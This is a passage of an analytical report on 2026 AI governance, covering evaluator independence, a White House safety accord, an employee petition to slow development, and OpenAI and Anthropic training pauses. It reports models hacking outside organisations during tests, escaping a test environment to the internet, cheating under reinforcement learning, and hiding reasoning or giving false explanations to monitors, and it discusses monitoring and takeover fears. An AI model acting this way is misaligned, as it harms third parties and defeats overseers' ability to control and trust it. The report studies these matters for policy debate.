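Krell's objection applies mainly to a general verdict that a company is safe. A small team can still find a specific fault, as the summer pilot showed, and may deter some misconduct if employees know the team could examine any project. A narrow assignment also suits a small team, provided nobody presents the result as approval of the whole company. AI agents let evaluators cover more material, but the Hugging Face inquiry suggests people need to check the agents' conclusions, which takes up the time the agents were meant to save.

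Evaluators' independence is harder to assess, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits that METR's need for strong working relationships affected how it designed the exercise and made it slower to challenge redactions. METR's wish to be invited back was enough to cause this, without any threat from a company.

Goodfire has a more obvious conflict. Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but assessing a possible buyer independently is still awkward. As far as its announcement shows, Apollo Research does not sell OpenAI assurance of that kind, but it does promote a monitoring product, Watcher, that AI companies could plausibly buy. People also move between these organisations.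 Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and METR hired Greenblatt after the inquiry.

Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, because the people best qualified to examine frontier models have usually worked with the companies that build them. Disclosure helps, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. An evaluator with that right can tell readers when a company's restrictions weakened a conclusion, though the company may still decline to invite the evaluator back.

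### The White House accord

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI wrote that the assessments in its November programme supported its obligations under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a different commitment from Altman's. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories met at the White House on 29 September.

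The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and has an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards.

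The accord requires an outside assessment of a company's controls. OpenAI can plausibly say that its November agreements satisfy this requirement, because several of the assessors will provide such an assessment. But the accord does not promise assessors the same access as an employee, so it is a much easier commitment to keep than Altman's. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

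A voluntary agreement can still be useful. It gives evaluators a public commitment to cite when a company refuses them access, and common standards would make it harder for each company to define independence for itself. But a company that breaks the agreement faces no new legal penalty, and one that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose another evaluator next time.

Zvi pointed out that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Illinois will require such checks under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The companies will still hire the auditors themselves.

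## Employees, slower training and models kept internal in 2026

Outside evaluators can report that an AI company is taking too many risks but cannot make it slow down. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition about slowing development, and over the next four months OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or postponed some training. Security incidents influenced most of those decisions more than the petition did.

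### The petition

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its signatories thought AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and feared that progress would then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing progress deliberately. They did not ask any company to stop training. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

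akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on 28 July. It had 1,134 names, 267 of them withheld from the public, and the largest groups worked at Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). The total later reached 1,171.

Some of these employees run the companies. Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, so it is hard to treat the petition as a staff demand that executives later gave in to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides gain if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone loses. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that he wanted companies to start designing ways to slow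 down before the government got involved.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition the day it appeared in the news, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The endorsement committed OpenAI to little, since its statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". Altman went a bit further in a podcast interview the same day, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but he was talking about the models that had broken out of OpenAI's tests.

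The government was less receptive. After Amodei made a similar appeal in September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the appeal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House did take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is a small part of what the signatories wanted and does not slow AI development.

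### Coxon's resignation and the September statements

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he rejected the argument that companies must keep going because their competitors will, and thought that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

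Both chief executives made statements within days. On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) attributed the change of tone to resignations and viral warnings as well as to the incidents. The next day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

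Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

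He also explained why he had changed his mind since 2023, when others first proposed a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

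Coxon's resignation is not one of Amodei's reasons, and three days is very little time for a company to decide to let outsiders in. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman, who endorsed the essay, said pacing had already been a major subject inside OpenAI for weeks. Coxon probably did more to make the public receptive. The Hugging Face incident also contributed to his resignation, since the investigators' report on it had helped persuade him to leave.

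### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI had started pausing work before Coxon resigned.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | When it would resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | After two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | After more evidence of alignment |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | After several weeks |
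| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No date reported |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Once the model met its safety standards |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | January 2027 |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Once its misuse filters improve |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days after training |

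According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, OpenAI attributed the August pauses to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its Astra model might be "Critical" at hacking, the top level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not cite demands from staff, though its staff presumably produced the evidence about Astra.

The two-week pause ended after OpenAI had isolated its research systems better, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI had said it wanted evidence that the model had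 stopped misbehaving before starting its largest run, but these measures only guard against misbehaviour and do not provide that evidence. By November the company was arranging for METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date, which may be the one it had held back.

The August pause does not seem to have kept GPT-6 Astra from customers for long. OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might be Critical, and it was on the market by 11 September.

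Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the start of September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause followed two incidents, and that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of them.

OpenAI stopped work again on 20 September, after a model got out of its test environment and reached the internet. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, describes a broader halt than August's, covering testing and tool use as well as training. If this account is right, the repairs made in August were not enough.

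Eight days later OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes this to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and adds that the company wanted to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is the clearest case of employees influencing a decision in 2026. The researchers raised a problem with a particular model inside the company, which is a safety researcher's ordinary job, and OpenAI still made the decision.

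On 18 November OpenAI gave its own account of the pauses and the delay. According to Inc. Russia's news page, it said its developers had needed more time to make GPT-6.1 Astra meet internal safety standards. It had also introduced Control Room, a system that tracks models' computing jobs inside the company and can stop them quickly. Neither KTVU nor Inc. Russia reports which tests the model had to pass. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the behaviour or decided to tolerate it.

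### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced three measures at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would not put new frontier models on general release for now, and it would wait 14 days before using each new model in research meant to make later models more capable.

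Amodei said no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the training delay. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had set up restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Before using major algorithm changes in training, it would assess whether they made models harder to monitor, a concern OpenAI's dismissed researchers had raised in the autumn.

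The announcement came six days after Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI considered their strongest models unsafe to release. That report cannot have caused the training delay, because, as *Same Song, New Ticker* on the blog Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new model.

The same blog objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can verify the delay. But it concedes that the schedule probably did change, because misleading investors in a prospectus is a legal risk. METR's researchers inside Anthropic may also be able to check. The blog's complaint about sales is stronger, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the pause on general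 release.

Six weeks is a significant concession because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but it is far less than the year or two Amodei had hoped for in September.

The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic can keep improving the models it has already pretrained and its competitors can continue as before. The delay could still be valuable if the reassigned employees use the time to find a serious flaw in how Anthropic trains its models.

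The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic exempts alignment and security research, but the exemption will be difficult to apply. For example, if a researcher asked the new model to write a program that spots failing training runs early, the program would help catch misbehaviour, but it would also save computing time and so speed up the next model. Anthropic decides whether such work is exempt. Amodei called the wait an experiment, and he wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

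Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised the more general objection in September. He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei largely accepts this objection. In his second essay he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he proposed that regulators be able to block both releases and internal use. Until a law gives regulators that power, Anthropic sets the conditions for ending its own pause.

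### Should the strongest models stay inside?

If a company keeps training models but stops releasing them to the public, only its own staff and perhaps a few partners can use the new ones. Elon Musk recommended roughly this approach in September. He thought that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could choose to withhold new abilities from the public.

Axios reported on 24 November that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to make this permanent for future frontier models. It had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) repeats their account that unreleased models were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. They blamed reinforcement learning, which can teach a capable model to cheat if cheating earns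 a higher score. They also said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

The sources are anonymous and the models are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the problem is. But the companies had already disclosed similar incidents, and the accounts of hidden reasoning fit the concerns that led OpenAI's researchers to propose an agreement on monitorability.

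Keeping a model internal does prevent criminals from asking it for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, unless somebody steals the weights or an employee cooperates. This is a considerable benefit, since Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's account bans have to guard against misuse every day among a very large number of users of released models.

Keeping a model internal offers much less protection against harm the model causes on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal training and testing. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into other organisations' systems during tests, without any customer asking them to. Anthropic discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations only by reviewing 141,000 test runs. A company that uses its strongest model heavily for programming and research gives it many more opportunities to cause harm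 than a test does, often with access to the systems that hold the model's own weights.

The company would also keep the benefits. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Anthropic and OpenAI can publish proofs, but mathematicians, hospitals and security firms elsewhere cannot put their own questions to the models. The imbalance is more serious in AI research. If the best model speeds up work on its successor, the companies that have it will pull further ahead of everyone else, including the people who are supposed to supervise them.

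Outside scrutiny would decline too. Customers and independent researchers find faults that a company's own staff miss, and companies usually publish a system card when they launch a model publicly. Embedded evaluators could provide some of this scrutiny, but OpenAI's agreement with Transluce does not allow it to publish results on internal-only models. Amodei's proposed law would extend risk assessments to models that companies use only internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

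Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The first point is right, and it also applies to Anthropic's own pause on general release. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This answer doesn't address the risks of models kept internal, although the company's August and September pauses did.

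Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under discussion, in which companies would offer their strongest models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would spread the benefits further, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it would not make the models easier to control.

### The case for halting training

Some of the employees wanted to stop training new models altogether. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If that happens, the company would have no reliable way to tell whether a model that passed its tests was safe or had fooled its testers. Restricting who could use the model would not help, so the only safe time to stop would be before training it.

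Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee in September. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and that he publicly called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. The committee has some authority over development as well as releases, so he has more opportunity to act on this view than most people who hold it.

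Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the first argument applies only to a pause that China does not join, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or of how the company would notice if it couldn't.

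That last question matters most because the promise to stop depends on it. Anthropic could answer it by stating in advance which findings would make it halt training and letting METR report whether they had occurred.

Amodei's argument about studying current models can support either side. If researchers can already learn so much from these models, they could continue that work during a halt. But he also argued that the models of 2023 were too simple to reveal much about today's, and today's may reveal just as little about the next ones. In that case, researchers would learn less and less as a long halt went on, and would eventually need a more capable model to study.

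### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, two days before the Axios report, Pachocki published the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that AI companies agree on common limits to progress and exceed them only if they understood their models' behavior well enough. OpenAI also released figures on its pretraining progress in the essay. Altman called it the most important thing the company had published in a while.

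Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. Companies rarely disclose these results for their newest models because competitors could use them to judge how well a training method works. OpenAI kept even GPT-4's size secret.

The figures are useful for an agreement because companies cannot keep to a common limit unless they know how close each of them is to it. A company that overestimates its rivals may also rush to catch up with progress they have not made. Publishing figures can correct that mistake, but it can just as easily show a rival that it is behind and needs to hurry. OpenAI took that risk without a promise that the others would publish their own figures.

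A limit of this kind would be hard to enforce on OpenAI's figures alone, because the company chose what to release and perplexity depends on the text used for the test. Companies would have to run the same test in front of somebody they all trusted. They may also need the government's help, since Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult. Much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit on pretraining and still produce a model that is far better at hacking.
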